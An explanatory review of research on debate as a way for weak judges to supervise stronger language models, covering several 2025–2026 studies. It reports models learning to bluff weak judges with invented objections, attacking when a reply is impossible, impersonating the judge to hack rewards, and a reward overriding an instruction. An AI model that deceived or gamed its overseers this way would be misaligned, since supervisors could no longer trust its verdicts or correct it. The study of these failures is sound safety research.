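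To test whether the judge or the critic was limiting accuracy, the researchers froze the proposer and trained critics on known answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore tell good solutions from bad ones better than it could convince the judge, which may partly explain why accuracy with debate stayed below the ceiling.

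Other ways of protecting the judge did worse than the baseline. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### When the judge rejects right answers

A 2026 research update, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, reported that accuracy rose even though the judge was badly hacked. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH. One version of the debate ended after the critic's first reply, and the other added a defense from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

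The researchers compared both versions of debate with consultancy, which they expected to perform worst, and RLVR, which they expected to perform best. In consultancy here, the proposer argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one. Accuracy on held-out problems, again measured on the initial proposal, rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions finished between consultancy and RLVR. When Qwen judged its own debates, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

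Kenton and colleagues used a single random seed and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also think the model had nearly mastered these problems before training, so they capped each response at 768 tokens. Some of the rise could therefore come from the model learning to finish within the cap, as happened with MACA, though the cap alone wouldn't explain why debate beat consultancy.

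After about 50 training steps in the longer version, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the answer key much less often, mainly because the judge was rejecting correct proposals. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed that the proposal looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving, which is possible even when the judge is wrong most of the time, because training compares each proposal with others for the same problem. In an invented example, the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 15% and 3%. If 80% of proposals are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 86% to about 31%. A right answer still receives more reward than a wrong one, though the average difference shrinks from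 0.60 to 0.12. The proposer would learn nothing from the judge if the bluffing made it equally likely to accept right and wrong answers.

### Better answers from a less honest critic

In both experiments, accuracy rose while the critic became less truthful. Kenton and colleagues accept this in principle. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and say it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned. They are less satisfied with the critic's actual behaviour, which included heavy use of bold type and capital letters.

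The critic can't simply be discarded after training, because in their experiment it shares one set of weights with the proposer. The deployed model has therefore also been rewarded for exaggerated and sometimes fabricated objections. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour rewarded in training spreads to other situations, but the critic's bluffing could spread in the same way. Separate weights would avoid some of this risk but double the memory needed for training. Neither experiment measured whether the trained model became more or less honest outside the debate game.

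Accuracy doesn't establish that the proposer is honest either, because the answer key covers only its final answer, not its reasoning. This may not matter much for a mathematics problem, but it would for a research proposal, where the reasoning is most of what the user needs.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. When they also told a critic to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy still improved, but the critic kept inventing errors. The proposer's improvement shows that the reward can override an instruction. A model that had learned to mislead its supervisors might be harder to correct, and Kenton and colleagues leave that case to future work.

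### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training two players is expensive and unstable, so it matters whether a fixed critic would be enough. Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, studied this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A judge scored each exchange. They then simulated training by selecting the samples that did best.

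Their method is called best-of-N. If N samples are ranked by score, with rank N the highest, then drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best selects the sample at rank k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 samples and n = 10, the top-ranked sample has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. A larger n simulates stronger training. Critiques are ranked in the opposite order, because the critic's goal is to get the judge to give the solution a low score. Choosing the critiques first, and then the solutions that still score well against them, roughly approximates self-play.

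Suppose the judge alone gives a wrong solution 0.8 and a right one 0.7, so selection favours the wrong one. After an ordinary critique, the scores might fall to 0.3 for the wrong solution and 0.6 for the right one, which reverses the choice. A critic selected for effectiveness might lower them to 0.1 and 0.4, but the right solution still scores higher. In this invented case, adding a critic corrects the choice, and a better critic doesn't change it further.

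Arcadia Alignment found much the same pattern on 28 difficult questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, where extra thinking by the proposer worked better than debate.

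One published example shows that the quality of an argument may matter little to the judge. The solution being judged is a program that uses a formula for the average length of a random walk. In the smallest interesting case, a walker starts at the centre of a star with two points and moves at random until it has visited both. The formula gives an average of 6 moves. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error in the formula, and the judge then put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. With a strong critique that gave 4 and called the formula wrong, the judge put the chance at zero. The correct average is 5 (one move out, one back, and three more on average to reach the other point), so the strong critique was right to reject the formula, but its own calculation was also wrong.

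The finding that training the critic adds nothing seems to conflict with other results. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the two players must train together. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that a critic trained alongside the generator beat a fixed one, but their method verifies some outputs, so it doesn't rely on a weak judge alone.

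The experiments' results are probably compatible. Best-of-N selects among answers to one question at a time, so a trick that works on one question can't spread to the next. In the Google DeepMind baseline, by contrast, the proposer's impersonation of the judge spread to nearly every problem, and a fixed critic might never learn to counter a trick like that. Arcadia Alignment's "unoptimised" critic was also stronger than it sounds, because each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques. Arcadia Alignment describes its result as inconclusive because it had too few samples to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

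### An experiment where the incentives failed

Models don't always learn from judged debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover–estimator debate, a protocol meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that nobody can check. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough to check. In theory, this favors an honest prover when the estimator is well calibrated.

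One experiment trained small Llama models as a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator gave each claim a probability p of being true and received a penalty of (y − p)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always answers 0.5 therefore gets a penalty of 0.25 on every claim. In the smallest model's training run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a published transcript from a larger model, the estimator stays near 0.5 on claims that don't follow from one another.

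Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They also say that scale alone doesn't explain it, but their experiment can't really support that claim, because the largest model had 8 billion parameters and they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100. They say that the results don't refute the protocol.

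The study also provides little evidence on whether weak judges can raise standalone accuracy. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims, so the supervisor was stronger than the debaters. The experiment supplied the candidate answer that the prover argued about, and the published results measure calibration and reward during training, not accuracy on new questions. The study does show that a game can reward honesty in theory without giving a small model anything it can learn from.

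### Using debates to improve the labels

Debate can also improve supervision before the strong model's training starts. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argue over whether a proposed answer was correct. They used true labels to train four 7-billion-parameter models to read a debate transcript and classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The four models' average predictions on a separate set of questions then became the labels for training the larger model.

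The table gives test accuracy. "Plain labels" come from a small model that read no debates, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model trained on true labels.

| Task | Small model | Large model, plain labels | Large model, debate labels | Ceiling | Gap recovered with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 69.2% |
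| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 70.0% |

Debate labels improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over plain labels, and also did better than labels made with consultancy on randomly assigned sides. The percentages in the last column make these gains look larger than they are. On AnthropicHH, which is about people's preferences between chatbot responses, even the ceiling is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so recovering 70% of the gap means very little. These percentages also aren't comparable with Google DeepMind's 45%, because that gap is measured from the peak accuracy of a model trained on the judge's verdicts, while the gap here is measured from the small model's own accuracy.

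Most of the improvement came from using four small models, each given different debates. With only one small model, the larger model gained between 0 and 0.2 points over plain labels. Lang and colleagues didn't include four small models trained without debates, so some of the gain may come simply from averaging.

The method also needs an answer key for half of the training questions. The small models use that half to learn how much to trust the arguments, then label the rest. This setup reasonably represents a supervisor who can check some questions but not all. The larger model classified existing answers, so the results don't show whether it would write better answers of its own.

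Two other studies fine-tuned models on debate verdicts. *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used judges that couldn't see the images under discussion, and *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) used a weaker model's verdicts on multilingual and multimodal tasks. Both report that the verdicts helped the models learn to reason.

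### What mathematics can and can't stand in for

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and the related post *When does debate help a weak judge?* both use code and logic puzzles, because researchers who began with research proposals or long projects couldn't tell whether the rewards were right. In the Google DeepMind baseline, accuracy fell while the reward rose, so researchers couldn't have detected the fall from the reward alone.

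Developers can also use an answer key to test when debate should help. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately weak judges labelled stronger models' answers, without training any models. Adding a critic improved the labels in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. They suggest testing, before using debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. On questions that nobody can check, a developer couldn't measure the critic's advantage directly, and would have to hope that results from checkable questions carry over.

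The answer key also helped researchers get debate to work. With it, Kenton and colleagues could see that accuracy held up with critiques of 50 to 150 words and collapsed without a limit. A developer without answers might notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but couldn't easily tell whether the critic was bluffing or the proposer had become worse. Choosing the word limit on mathematics and applying it to another subject assumes the same limit is right for both.

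Mathematics is also unusually easy for a weak judge. Many disputes depend on a step that the judge can check, and the judge in the main experiment could solve two thirds of the problems without help. Questions about research strategy or competing values may have no such step, and a flattering or plausible argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, which brings the test closer to that situation, but each problem still had one definite answer.

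The experiments also used AI judges, and in the Google DeepMind study the judge and the debaters came from the same family of models. Human judges might fall for different deceptive arguments. Taking eight verdicts from one judge doesn't remove a bias that all eight share. Carro and colleagues found that weighting the votes of several human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method they tried for combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly.

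For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training with small models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the correct answers. This would catch tricks that fool only the weak judge, but not wrong answers that both judges believe. On questions nobody can check, there would be no independent way to measure how often both are wrong.
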